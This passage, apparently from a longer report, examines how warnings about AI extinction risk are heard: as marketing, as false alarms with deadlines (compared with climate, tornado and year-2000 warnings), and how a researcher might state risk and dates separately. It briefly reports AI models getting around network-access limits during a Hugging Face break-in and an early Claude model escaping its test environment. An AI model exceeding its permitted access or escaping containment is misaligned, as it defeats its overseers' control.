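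Vinsel has often made this kind of complaint about outsiders. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 piece in which he criticises academics for studying the latest hyped technology when other technologies are already doing harm. Seymour extends the term to a company's own researchers, who help to make the company's claims rather than borrowing them. Reporters can produce criti-hype too. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Bode complains that news agencies gave Anthropic "a lot of free marketing" by reporting that it wanted a pause before humanity lost control of AI. He says the company's post was mostly about software that can now build other software.

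Marcus makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on anyone trying to sell anything. He thinks most "doomers" meant well and wanted to slow the companies down, but gave them "essentially free publicity" by insisting that AGI was close. He suspects the hype also helped convince the US government that it had to have the technology. Salon (2024) had already argued that the people who warned about AGI did more than anyone to start the race, by popularising the idea, organising conferences and joining the leading companies.

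### What people do when they notice a motive

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, described how people learn about the tactics of advertisers and salespeople and use that knowledge to cope with them. The model predicts that a message will mean something different to someone once she recognises a tactic in it. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on the review site Yelp has no hygiene grade. One diner may assume this is a glitch, while another, who has thought about why a restaurant might leave the grade out, may suspect something sinister.

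A warning from a company's own staff is easy to hear as advertising. Friestad and Wright distinguish what people know about persuasion, about the speaker and about the topic. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people who know little about the topic rely more on what they know about persuasion. Few listeners can judge whether training might give an AI aims that nobody intended, but nearly all of them know that companies exaggerate. So when an Anthropic researcher says that AI could kill everyone, a listener who can't assess the claim may instead ask what the researcher stands to gain.

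A company's warning about its own product may attract more suspicion than a boast, even though bad news might seem more honest. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* reports an experiment in which negative claims made people much more aware of being persuaded, and more sceptical, than positive claims did. This contradicted the researchers' own theory. They suggest that people pay more attention to negative claims and so think harder about why someone is making them. The experiment didn't involve a company warning about its own technology, so it is only a hint that people would react to such a warning in the same way.

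Suspicion of one sales tactic may also grow into a general belief such as "all advertising is untruthful", according to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*. Someone who has caught an AI company exaggerating might then dismiss a professor who has nothing to sell. But later experiments have found that recognising a tactic sometimes makes a message more credible, if the tactic itself seems credible. The model explains how a listener comes to hear a warning as marketing, but it can't show whether she is right, because people can see a motive that isn't there.

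### From a future machine to one on sale

Advertisements are normally for things people can buy. Since nobody can buy a superintelligence, a listener who has decided that a warning about one is an advertisement will tend to assume that it is about a product people can already subscribe to, such as Claude.

Serazio jokes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". The joke treats the AI that handles emails today and an AI that could wipe out civilisation, which doesn't exist yet, as the same technology. In the summary above Seymour's article, insiders warn that "their products could wipe out humanity", although Hubinger had written that the risk from present models was low.

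In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report about its fear that F-150 pickups might soon burst into flames, and explaining that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He finds the AI companies' warnings equally absurd. But people already drive F-150s, while the warnings are about future AI. A closer analogy would be Ford warning about a vehicle it hopes to build in 2030. That would still be peculiar, and people would still want to know why Ford didn't stop.

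Some speakers have tried to separate their warnings about future AI from today's products. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as its first example of "AI Panic Marketing", and quotes him as saying that current AI tools "aren't very scary"; he was worried about later ones. A listener who suspects a sales pitch may give little weight to that distinction.

Unlike someone who buys its products, an investor in Anthropic is paying for profits the company might make in ten years, so the value of her shares can depend heavily on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. A critic who thinks the warnings are aimed at investors can therefore recognize that they describe a future system and still call them advertising.

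### Four claims that come apart

Calling a warning "marketing" can mean that the speaker doesn't believe it, that it helps sales, that it is false, or that it draws attention away from present harms. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a locksmith who warns his street about a burglar may believe the warning and be right, even if it also sells locks and makes his neighbours forget about a broken street lamp.

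Critics of the warnings combine the claims in different ways. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he calls their superintelligence a fantasy. The technology journalist Brian Merchant also thinks the warning is false, but he writes in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) that it may strengthen the movement against the companies. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) dismisses the insiders' predictions as self-promotion. He then writes that "the existential threat is very real", though he means something short of an apocalypse, such as AI attacks on critical infrastructure.

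### Do they believe it?

The best evidence that the warnings are sincere is that they began before there was anything to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares had both been working on the problem for years when ChatGPT came out. Even Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, dates the worry about rogue AI to online subcultures of the early 2000s, though he thinks ChatGPT then turned their "if" into a "when".

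At least one executive was also discussing advanced AI before he had a company to promote. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussing superintelligence in October 2013, when Amodei had no AI company and didn't work in technology. Alexander also quotes The New Yorker on OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser. Hedley suggested to executives that a coalition of AI labs might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, but he remembers that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If the warning was a sales pitch, it is odd that Hedley made it privately to colleagues, and odder that Brockman didn't see how it could help sales.

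Coxon's denial is weak evidence by itself, because anyone staging a stunt would deny it. His resignation is better evidence. People sometimes make expensive mistakes, but they seldom give up large sums to advertise a former employer. Alexander thinks resigning probably cost Coxon millions of dollars in shares. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he could have lost about $2 million by refusing.

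This doesn't show that every statement from an AI company is candid. Someone can believe in a danger for ten years and still time and word his warnings to suit his business. Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", but in the same testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, he allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

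### Does it sell?

In July 2026 Anthropic ran an advertisement about the dangers of AI during a World Cup quarter-final. It opened with a burning house. A voice asked who would hit the brakes if necessary, and the picture cut to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions." Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, thought the ad was meant to convince viewers that Anthropic were the good guys.

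So at least one company thought it could win customers by talking about danger. But the commercial was selling trustworthiness. It didn't present the danger of future models as evidence that Claude is good at office work today, which is the link the "work emails" argument depends on. It also attracted a good deal of mockery, and Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire. Other AI commercials sell convenience. Serazio studied more than seventy and found themes including efficiency and "entrepreneurial empowerment".

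Seymour's republished essay *The extinction pitch* (2026) notes that apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt" the companies' valuations and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks such claims must ruin a company, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped. Investors could also see that the models were improving fast, and Anthropic might be worth more if its staff had not given the warnings.

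The warnings also have drawbacks for the companies. Axios reports that people outside the companies increasingly hear them as a safety alarm, and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In a study by Hou and colleagues, alarming articles lowered participants' opinion of AI, although people can disapprove of a product and still use it.

Alexander thinks the most popular version of the marketing reading is that the companies want the government to decide that only a few large, well-connected firms can be trusted with AI. This is more plausible than the "work emails" argument, since established firms can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival. But it fits some proposals much better than others. A licence that costs $50 million a year might suit Anthropic very well, while a ban on superintelligence would stop the leading companies from building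 what they have raised so much money to build.

An experiment could test the effect on customers directly. Researchers could show a thousand managers who buy software a product page from an invented AI company. For half of them, the page would include a statement by the company's head of safety that its future systems could kill everyone. Each manager would then decide how much of a budget to spend on the product and say how capable and trustworthy it seemed. If Serazio is right, the statement should make the product seem more capable and raise spending. The effect on investors could be quite different, and testing it would require a similar experiment that asks professional investors about the company's shares.

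### Is it false, and does it distract?

A motive to sell is a reason to give a warning less weight, but it is not evidence that the warning is false. Suppose a listener believes that Anthropic's staff would talk about extinction whether or not there was any danger. Then she learns nothing from their warning and should go back to whatever she thought before she heard it, without lowering her estimate of the danger any further. If she concludes that "they're only selling something, so AI must be safe", she is treating an uninformative warning as evidence of safety.

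Many researchers with less to sell are also worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This makes it hard to maintain that the companies invented the fear, though academics can be wrong, and some hope for grants or jobs in the industry. Some people with a business interest in AI also play down the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for their work on modern AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his business should discount LeCun's reassurance too.

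Seymour's thermostat argument is a better objection, because it would count against the warning whoever gave it. It depends on whether a system needs goals in some deep sense to be dangerous. A chess program has no inner life, but it will reliably take a careless opponent's queen. Seymour's own example is also awkward for him. He writes that nothing "went rogue" when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, since OpenAI had set them hacking tasks and relaxed their usual constraints. But by his account they also got around OpenAI's limits on their network access, which is a small version of what the researchers fear.

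Whether the warnings distract from present harms is a separate question. Marcus thinks "unrealistic melodrama" takes attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent sign of this in individual readers, but they tested the public's responses to headlines, not how a parliamentary committee divides its limited time. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) raises a different problem, that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. That harm comes from overstating today's products, so a warning that was clearly about a future system would contribute less to it.

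People can worry about both dangers at once. Two weeks earlier, the same magazine published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, in which Garrison Lovely treats AI's existential risks as real and argues that managing them will require taking on the industry's concentrated power.

### Would a company that expected superintelligence sell advertisements?

Some sceptics judge AI companies by their actions rather than their statements. They argue that a company whose leaders really expected a superintelligence in three years wouldn't bother putting advertisements in a chatbot or hiring more programmers.

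People who expect superintelligence soon have called this a fallacy, with good reason. Training the next model is extremely expensive, and advertisements bring in money now. Many investors don't believe in superintelligence and want to see revenue before they put in more. Programmers are useful until an AI can replace them. The leaders may also be unsure. If they think superintelligence has an even chance of arriving within three years, they also have to plan for the even chance that it won't and they will still have an ordinary business to run.

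A company's conduct is still some evidence about its timeline. The evidence is stronger the more differently the company would have acted if its leaders had expected something else. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders expect superintelligence within three years. She guesses that leaders who expect it would sell advertisements 60% of the time, and leaders who don't would do so 90% of the time. If the company sells advertisements, she should lower her estimate to 40%.

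She could learn more from other conduct. For example, the company might cancel a huge order of chips to pay for a product that can't make a profit for fifteen years. She might think leaders who expect superintelligence soon would do this 5% of the time and other leaders 40% of the time. Her estimate should then fall from 50% to about 11%. The most informative decisions are those that make sense only if superintelligence is far away, especially when they use up money or chips the company would need to build it.

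Even then, she has learned what the leaders expect, and they may be wrong. She has learned almost nothing about the conditional risk, because Soares and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's business plan.

The decision to keep building is more relevant to the threat, since it is hard to see why people would work on something they thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Seymour himself gives their answer, which is that they believe reckless people will build it if conscientious people don't. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that the executives are scared of what they are building and want somebody to defuse the race, but generally don't believe anyone can. A person can find that reasoning self-serving, as Newport does with his imaginary Ford report, and still accept that frightened people might follow it.

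## Deadlines and false alarms with other hazards

David Krueger expects that if the world still looks normal when 2027 ends, many people will decide that the whole case for worrying about AI was wrong. Helen Toner fears a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment" that would also hurt people who never gave a short timeline. Nobody can check either prediction yet, but scientists and officials have warned the public about other hazards for decades, sometimes with dates that passed without the predicted disaster.

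### "12 years to save the planet"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a report on warming of 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, summarise its finding that the world was likely to reach that level "between 2030 and 2052 if the current rate of warming continues". The Guardian's headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", and this soon became the slogan "12 years to save the planet".

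Experts disagree about where the 12-year figure came from. Asayama and colleagues trace it to the early end of the range, which ran from 2030, then 12 years away, to 2052, then 34 years away. Wagner and Samaras, in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, trace it to the finding that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would mean cutting emissions by about half by 2030 and to net zero by around mid-century. The Guardian's wording fits their account better, because limiting a catastrophe, like cutting emissions, is something people do. Neither account makes 2030 the date of a catastrophe. Wagner and Samaras also point out that headlines usually omit "about" and "around". Reports of AI forecasts can omit "as early as" in the same way.

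A deadline can also be the last date for starting the work. Researchers in Utrecht and Oxford looked for the latest year in which governments could begin cutting emissions sharply and still avoid dangerous warming. The University of Oxford reported that, by this definition, the deadline for 1.5 °C had already passed unless governments took radical action. Such a deadline comes before the danger by the lead time, so someone who hears that it has passed and sees nothing unusual could easily take the warning for a false alarm.

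Asayama and colleagues understand why campaigners like deadlines, since running out of time is easier to grasp than a gigatonne of carbon dioxide. But they think the 2030 deadline could backfire. Governments might look for ways to extend it instead of cutting emissions, for example by cooling the planet with technology that reflects sunlight away from it. Politicians might use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian rule. If no disaster has arrived by then, the public might become cynical and stop trusting climate science. Asayama and colleagues want the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly, because its silence looks like agreement.

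Wagner and Samaras defend the deadline, though they agree that it is too precise and that the world won't end in 2030. They write that ten to 12 years is "close enough to focus minds" and long enough to make large changes. It also suits the lead time those changes need, since a car sold in 2020 could still be on the road in 2040. HotWhopper's blog post *Don't kill climate deadlines* (2019) argues that scientists should put up with attacks after a missed deadline, because being blamed for letting a disaster happen would be worse.

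Both sides have a point, but neither has much evidence. Asayama and colleagues concede that the youth climate movement suggests deadlines can create urgency. Their fear about lost trust is still a prediction, because 2030 is more than three years away. When 2030 comes, climate scientists will at least have a temperature record to show the public, while an AI researcher would have no comparable record after an uneventful 2027.

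The two dangers also differ in whether the harm comes gradually or all at once. Wagner and Samaras quote the climate scientist Kate Marvel, who calls climate change "a slope we slide down" and not a cliff. Even if the world misses 1.5 °C, preventing any further warming still helps. Soares and Yudkowsky do describe superintelligence as a cliff, because they think humanity will get only one try, but they say nobody knows how far away the edge is. Attaching a year to their warning would add precision they don't claim to have.

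### What tornado warnings show

Tornadoes provide much better evidence about false alarms, because the US National Weather Service issues many warnings and records what happens after each one. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes et al., 2007) gives a false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, of 76% for 2003. The ratio was still about 75% in the 2010s. People in Oklahoma still take shelter, so a few false alarms are not enough to destroy belief in a warning.

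Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to look for evidence that false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. They compared areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill between 12% and 29% more people and injure between 14% and 32% more. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

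Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualty counts that people had stopped responding to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event, and asked what they had done. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. By their figures, a share ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any action.

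The people Trainor and colleagues interviewed didn't seem to have noticed the false alarms. When asked to rate how often these happened on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they took action. It is hard to see how false alarms that people don't remember could discourage them from acting. Perhaps people learn from experience without keeping count, or perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some way the researchers didn't measure. The researchers urge caution about the result.

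For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. The false alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they said they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, possibly because people who take warnings seriously also pay more attention to how they turn out. Trainor and colleagues review earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, most of which also found no cry wolf effect.

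The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, while the surveys relied on memory and could not include anyone a tornado had killed. The county ratios are also rough. In the data that Lim and colleagues used, a typical participant's county had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one more tornado would change its ratio by about eight percentage points. The ratio was 100% for about 30% of participants. Such noise can hide a real effect, especially a modest one. But the two studies that found an effect compared places that may differ in ways statistical controls cannot remove, and only 11% of the households that Trainor's team tried to reach took part.

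### False alarms in the laboratory

An experiment avoids the problem of comparing different places because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. Some of the 354 students also got advice on when to salt.

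In one version, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms. In another, 38 of 56 were. The students who got the extra nine false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. The effect was moderate even though the false alarm ratio rose only from 64% to 68%.

The students who stopped following the advice were making a mistake. Following all 56 recommendations would have cost $56,000 and avoided $90,000 in penalties, even though two thirds of them were false alarms. Telling students the probability of a freeze increased compliance more than reducing false alarms did. Lim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against a false alarm effect, because fewer false alarms didn't significantly increase compliance. Both descriptions can be accurate if trust is easier to lose than to win back.

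The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz had studied more frightening false alarms much earlier. *Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes a series of experiments in which people expected an electric shock. In one, three successive warnings lasted three minutes in total, and people could protect themselves any time before the shock was due. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz suspected that the timing of this decision was key to how fear and protective behaviour were related, so he next varied how long people had to decide. He also varied the probability of the threat and tested whether explaining a false alarm could restore credibility. He considered the false alarm effect strong and reliable. But his subjects were waiting for a shock in a laboratory and could notice and remember every cancelled threat, whereas someone at home with the television on may barely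 notice when a tornado warning expires.

Trust in warnings does occasionally collapse outside the laboratory. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State where a siren kept going off for no reason. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents, and eventually he found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision.

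### What counts as a false alarm?

The term "false alarm" can cover very different events, such as a siren that goes off by accident and a forecast of a storm that then weakens. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them suspected forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a faulty siren or a test.

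A warning also officially counts as a false alarm if the tornado touches down just outside the warned area. Barnes and colleagues object that this count misrepresents both the number of real false alarms and the skill of the forecasters. A family who watched the tornado cross the next field would see the warning as a near miss. The Global Disaster Preparedness Center's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises officials to explain why false alarms and near misses happen, and to tell the public both what they know and what they don't.

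The dispute over the recent break-ins by AI models could go the same way. If nothing worse happens in the next few years, Coxon and Hubinger will remember a near miss, while the security specialists who saw the break-ins as a familiar problem will remember a false alarm.

Saying nothing can also reduce trust. Trainor and colleagues describe research by Ripberger and others that linked lower trust in the National Weather Service to tornadoes it failed to warn about, as well as to false alarms. An AI researcher who keeps quiet to protect her reputation could lose it anyway if the danger arrives and people learn she saw it coming.

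### When a repair looks like a false alarm

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that this error would shut down banks, hospitals and power grids. Programmers had worked on the problem for more than a decade before most of the public heard about it. Governments spent billions on repairs, and Russia and the United States cooperated to stop a computer fault from setting off a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people now remember the year-2000 problem as a panic about nothing.

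People should have expected a quiet New Year's Day both if the fault was never serious and if it was serious but programmers repaired it in time. The quiet day therefore can't show which explanation is right.

Other evidence could show whether the year 2000 repairs were needed. A programmer could take an unrepaired copy of a bank's software, set its clock to 2000 and see what broke. Repair teams could publish the faults they had found and say what each would have done. Researchers could also compare organisations that made repairs with similar ones that didn't. Sceptics often point out that Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the American spending was unnecessary, although countries that did little may have relied less on computers or bought software that somebody else had already repaired. The answer could also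 vary between systems, so a payroll program might have had a real fault even if planes were never going to crash.

AI companies make repairs too, as Anthropic reported doing after an early version of Claude Mythos Preview escaped from its test environment. Customers who used only the final version could not tell, without looking at the test records, whether the company had fixed a real problem or worried about nothing.

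"We prevented it" can also become an excuse for a failed prediction. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from 2025, anticipates that if "AI 2027" doesn't come true, somebody could argue that the scenario changed the outcome by going viral. To make that claim credible, they would need to show what changed, such as a company cancelling a planned training run. They should also say in advance what would count as prevention. This was easier with the year-2000 problem, because everyone knew the date and programmers knew how to fix the software, whereas nobody has an agreed way to make a superintelligence safe.

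### Who pays when an AI forecast fails?

The same post, which doesn't deny that the danger is real, proposes that people worried about AI pause and reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025. Its author recalls parents who had lived through warnings about unbreathable air, overpopulation and the year 2000, and who greeted each new one with "Oh. Yep. This again." For listeners like them, false alarms about other hazards had made warnings about AI less credible before any of those warnings included a date.

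A commenter replied that 2028 was a terrible test. He said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that most people didn't expect anything especially terrible by 2028. The test would count a quiet 2028 against people who had predicted it would be quiet. This is what Toner fears, although the person who proposed this test was sympathetic to the cause.

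The tornado studies can't show how likely one person's missed date is to reduce trust in another's warnings, because all the tornado warnings come from one agency. Warnings about AI come from people who disagree, as Kokotajlo and Erdil do about timelines. To test for this effect, researchers could tell half of a group that a forecaster had wrongly predicted superintelligence by a certain year. Everyone would then read a warning from a different scientist, who gave no date, and rate how much they believed her. If those who had heard about the failed forecast believed her less, Toner would be right to worry.

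A year without a catastrophe might not look like a false alarm, either. If AI keeps getting more powerful, people may find the warnings more believable in 2028 than they did in 2023, even though nobody has died. But five years of useful help from a chatbot may also convince them that AI is harmless. Krueger's prediction depends on which impression is stronger.

### How many false alarms is a wolf worth?

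Katja Grace, who has led several surveys of AI researchers, thinks people are too afraid of crying wolf. The boy in the fable lied, but people now use the phrase about anyone whose honest warning turns out to be wrong. A warning can be worth giving even when the danger is unlikely, so most good warnings about unlikely dangers should turn out to be false alarms. If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as an alarm, she argues, up to 99 false alarms can be worth it to stop one attack.

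Suppose responding to an alarm costs $1 and losing the flock costs $100. If responding always saves the flock, it is worth doing as long as there are fewer than 99 false alarms for each real one. If responding works only half the time, the break-even point falls from 99 false alarms to 49.

One objection is that the shepherd isn't the one who has to get out of bed. A neighbour who comes running also pays 1, but suppose he would lose only 10 if the wolf got the flock:

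| Share of alarms that are real | Cost of 100 alarms, to each person | Loss prevented for the shepherd | Loss prevented for the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 2,000 | 200 |

The neighbour should come only if at least one alarm in ten is real. If one in twenty is real, the shepherd is right to keep shouting, but the neighbour is also right to stay in bed, so nobody comes when there is a wolf. This happens even though both are sensible and honest. The shepherd can avoid it only by shouting less often or by asking for something that is less trouble for his neighbour.

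With AI, extinction would kill the neighbours as well as the shepherd. But responding to the warning would burden some people far more than others. Writing a warning may take a researcher an afternoon, whereas a ban on superintelligence could deprive a patient of the medicine she is waiting for and an investor of most of his savings. Grace's arithmetic therefore supports small precautions much more easily than a ban, and people who think the probability of extinction is close to zero will reject even those.

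Grace would like people to keep records of forecasters' predictions and score them, instead of denouncing every warning that doesn't come true. This works well for tornadoes because each warning covers a named area for a set time, and after a few hundred warnings anyone can see how good the forecaster is. An undated warning about AI never expires, so it can't be scored this way.

The false alarm ratio would be useless for judging warnings of human extinction, even if they were dated. Until extinction happens, every warning whose date has passed is a false alarm, so the ratio is 100% whether or not the danger is real, and afterwards nobody would be alive to correct it. Researchers can score predictions about smaller events, such as how soon AI will automate a certain job, but these mostly test a forecaster's timeline, not her claim about the threat.

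False alarms may also do more harm to AI warnings than the tornado studies suggest. People in Oklahoma know that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm can only make them doubt the forecast. Many people doubt that superintelligence is possible, so they could take a missed date as evidence that the danger isn't real.

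## Ways to state a danger and its date separately

A radio producer asks a researcher to sum up her fears in one sentence, and she says "AI could kill everyone." She is the forecaster from the first invented example, who thinks a superintelligence is 20% likely to arrive by the end of 2030, 50% likely by 2036 and 80% likely by 2050. If one arrives, whatever the year, she thinks there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone. Listeners can't learn any of this from her sentence, but she could change it in seven ways that would help.

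| Method | Mistake it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Name the system | Product reading | Judgment and theories of language |
| State the condition | Hearing a prophecy that AI *will* kill everyone | Judgment and logic |
| Give current models their own sentence | Product reading | Judgment |
| Give the probability and its period together | Confusing the conditional risk with the risk by a date | Experiments on car crashes, floods and rain |
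| Give a range of years | Near-term reading, or treating one year as a deadline | Judgment, and one experiment on AI and jobs |
| Say what would change the estimate | Marketing reading, or the charge that nothing could prove the speaker wrong | Judgment |
| Argue from lead time | Assuming that a danger worth mentioning now must be close | Judgment and logic |

None of the experiments described earlier tested what listeners thought an AI warning meant. Even the methods supported by experiments therefore rely on evidence about other hazards or other questions.

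### Rewriting the warning

The researcher can start by replacing "AI" with "a machine far smarter than any human, which nobody has built yet". "Superintelligence" would be shorter, but many people don't know the word. "AGI" is a problem because people disagree about whether it already exists. In his Forethought essay, Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can plan for from the valley but can't agree on whether they have entered once the mist closes in. He mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that the best current AI already counts as AGI. Anyone who agrees will think a warning about AGI is about products already on sale.

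A new label may not change what people want done. When American researchers asked some people about "AI" and others about "robots", the term made no difference to whether they thought the technology needed careful management. But the researchers didn't ask which machine people were picturing. The longer description also sounds like science fiction, so some listeners will stop paying attention.

Next she adds the condition: "If anyone builds a machine like that, it could kill everyone." The "if" makes clear that people still have a choice. It also means a year without a superintelligence doesn't count against her claim about the danger. The word "could" doesn't state a condition. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, calls Coxon's wording conditional because Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill us all, but Coxon didn't name anything that would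 have to happen first.

The stated condition has to be the one the probability applies to. Her 20% covers every future in which a superintelligence arrives, including those in which developers have learned to control it. Suppose she thinks they have an even chance of learning in time, and that nobody dies if they do. Then she must put the risk from a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control at 40%, and "if someone builds one without knowing how to control it, there's a 20% chance" would give only half her estimate.

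Another way is to add a separate sentence about current models, such as "I think the risk from today's chatbots is low." Hubinger wrote a similar sentence, but only in a follow-up post. The drawback is that anyone can quote the sentence on its own as reassurance.

She also has to choose whether to state the 20% risk once someone has built the machine or the 16% risk by 2050. Speakers often don't say which kind they mean. Axios summed up researchers' estimates of AI catastrophe as odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher", without giving a period. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving was clearer about the system and the event in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), where he put the chance that "we all die" because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That sentence has no date, and the 50% could be his overall estimate or his estimate of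 the risk if such a system is built. If it is his overall estimate and he thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds such a system, the risk if it is built is 62.5%.

The seat-belt and flood experiments show that the period over which a risk is stated changes how people react to it, and the rain study shows that many people don't know what a percentage refers to. So this method has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from other subjects. The drawback is that a number can look like a measurement when it is only a judgment. Numbers are also easy to misreport. CNN, for example, changed Hubinger's "more than" to "under". Writing "more than one in ten" instead of ">10%" would at least prevent that mistake.

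She gives the date as a range. UC Merced reported that in Menon and Zhang's experiment, the date of a forecast about jobs made little difference to people's views, though people who campaign on AI may worry that a distant year will make listeners stop caring.

Then she says what would change her mind about the date and, separately, about the danger. If AI still can't do most AI research in 2032, she will move her dates later but keep the 20%. If researchers find a reliable way to give an AI the aims they intend, she will lower the 20% but keep her dates. Davila Montenegro asks forecasters for this kind of openness about assumptions. It may also make her sound less like a salesperson, since advertisers seldom tell customers what would prove an advertisement wrong. But critics will hold her to what she said.

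Finally, she explains why she is raising the subject now. Otherwise, a listener may assume that the danger must be close. Russell used his asteroid example to argue that preparation has to start early, and she could similarly argue that international rules take decades to agree. She must be ready to defend that estimate, and the argument won't persuade a listener who doesn't believe in the danger at all.

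The whole warning now reads:

> Companies are trying to build a machine far smarter than any human. Nobody has one yet, and I think the risk from today's chatbots is low. But if someone builds one, I think there's about a one in five chance that it kills everyone. I don't know when that machine will come. I'd give it one chance in five by the end of 2030 and an even chance by 2036, with one chance in five that nobody will have built it by the end of 2050. That makes the risk of everyone dying by then about 16%. If AI still can't do most AI research in 2032, I'll move my dates later. If someone finds a reliable way to control such a machine, I'll lower my estimate of the chance that it kills everyone. International rules could take decades to agree, so I want governments to start now.

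It takes about a minute to read aloud. A newspaper might print two sentences of it, under a headline that someone else wrote.

### What a headline has to keep

A headline for this warning could be "If built, superintelligent AI could kill everyone, researcher warns". In nine words, it includes the system, the event and the condition, and attributes the view to one person. It omits the probability, which matters because people often take "could" to mean something fairly likely. An editor with more room should restore "one in five chance" first.

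The warning can omit the dates, because "if built" already makes clear that the machine doesn't exist, and no single year can represent a range from 2030 to beyond 2050. Omitting them is much better than keeping only the earliest one.

Some shorter versions are worse. "AI has 16% chance of killing everyone by 2050" reports her number correctly, but many readers will think of the AI they know. "AI has 20% chance of killing everyone by 2050" is false because it attaches her conditional risk to a date. Chen's headline about Coxon made a similar mistake by combining one man's probability with another man's deadline.

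When the date is part of the speaker's claim, it has to stay. In the headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), nine experts warned that AI could kill us all "Very Soon", but in the post below it Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade". "This Decade" is also two words and would have been accurate for Coxon. If the other experts had different dates in mind, the editor could have left the date out.

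### Ord's case for broad timelines

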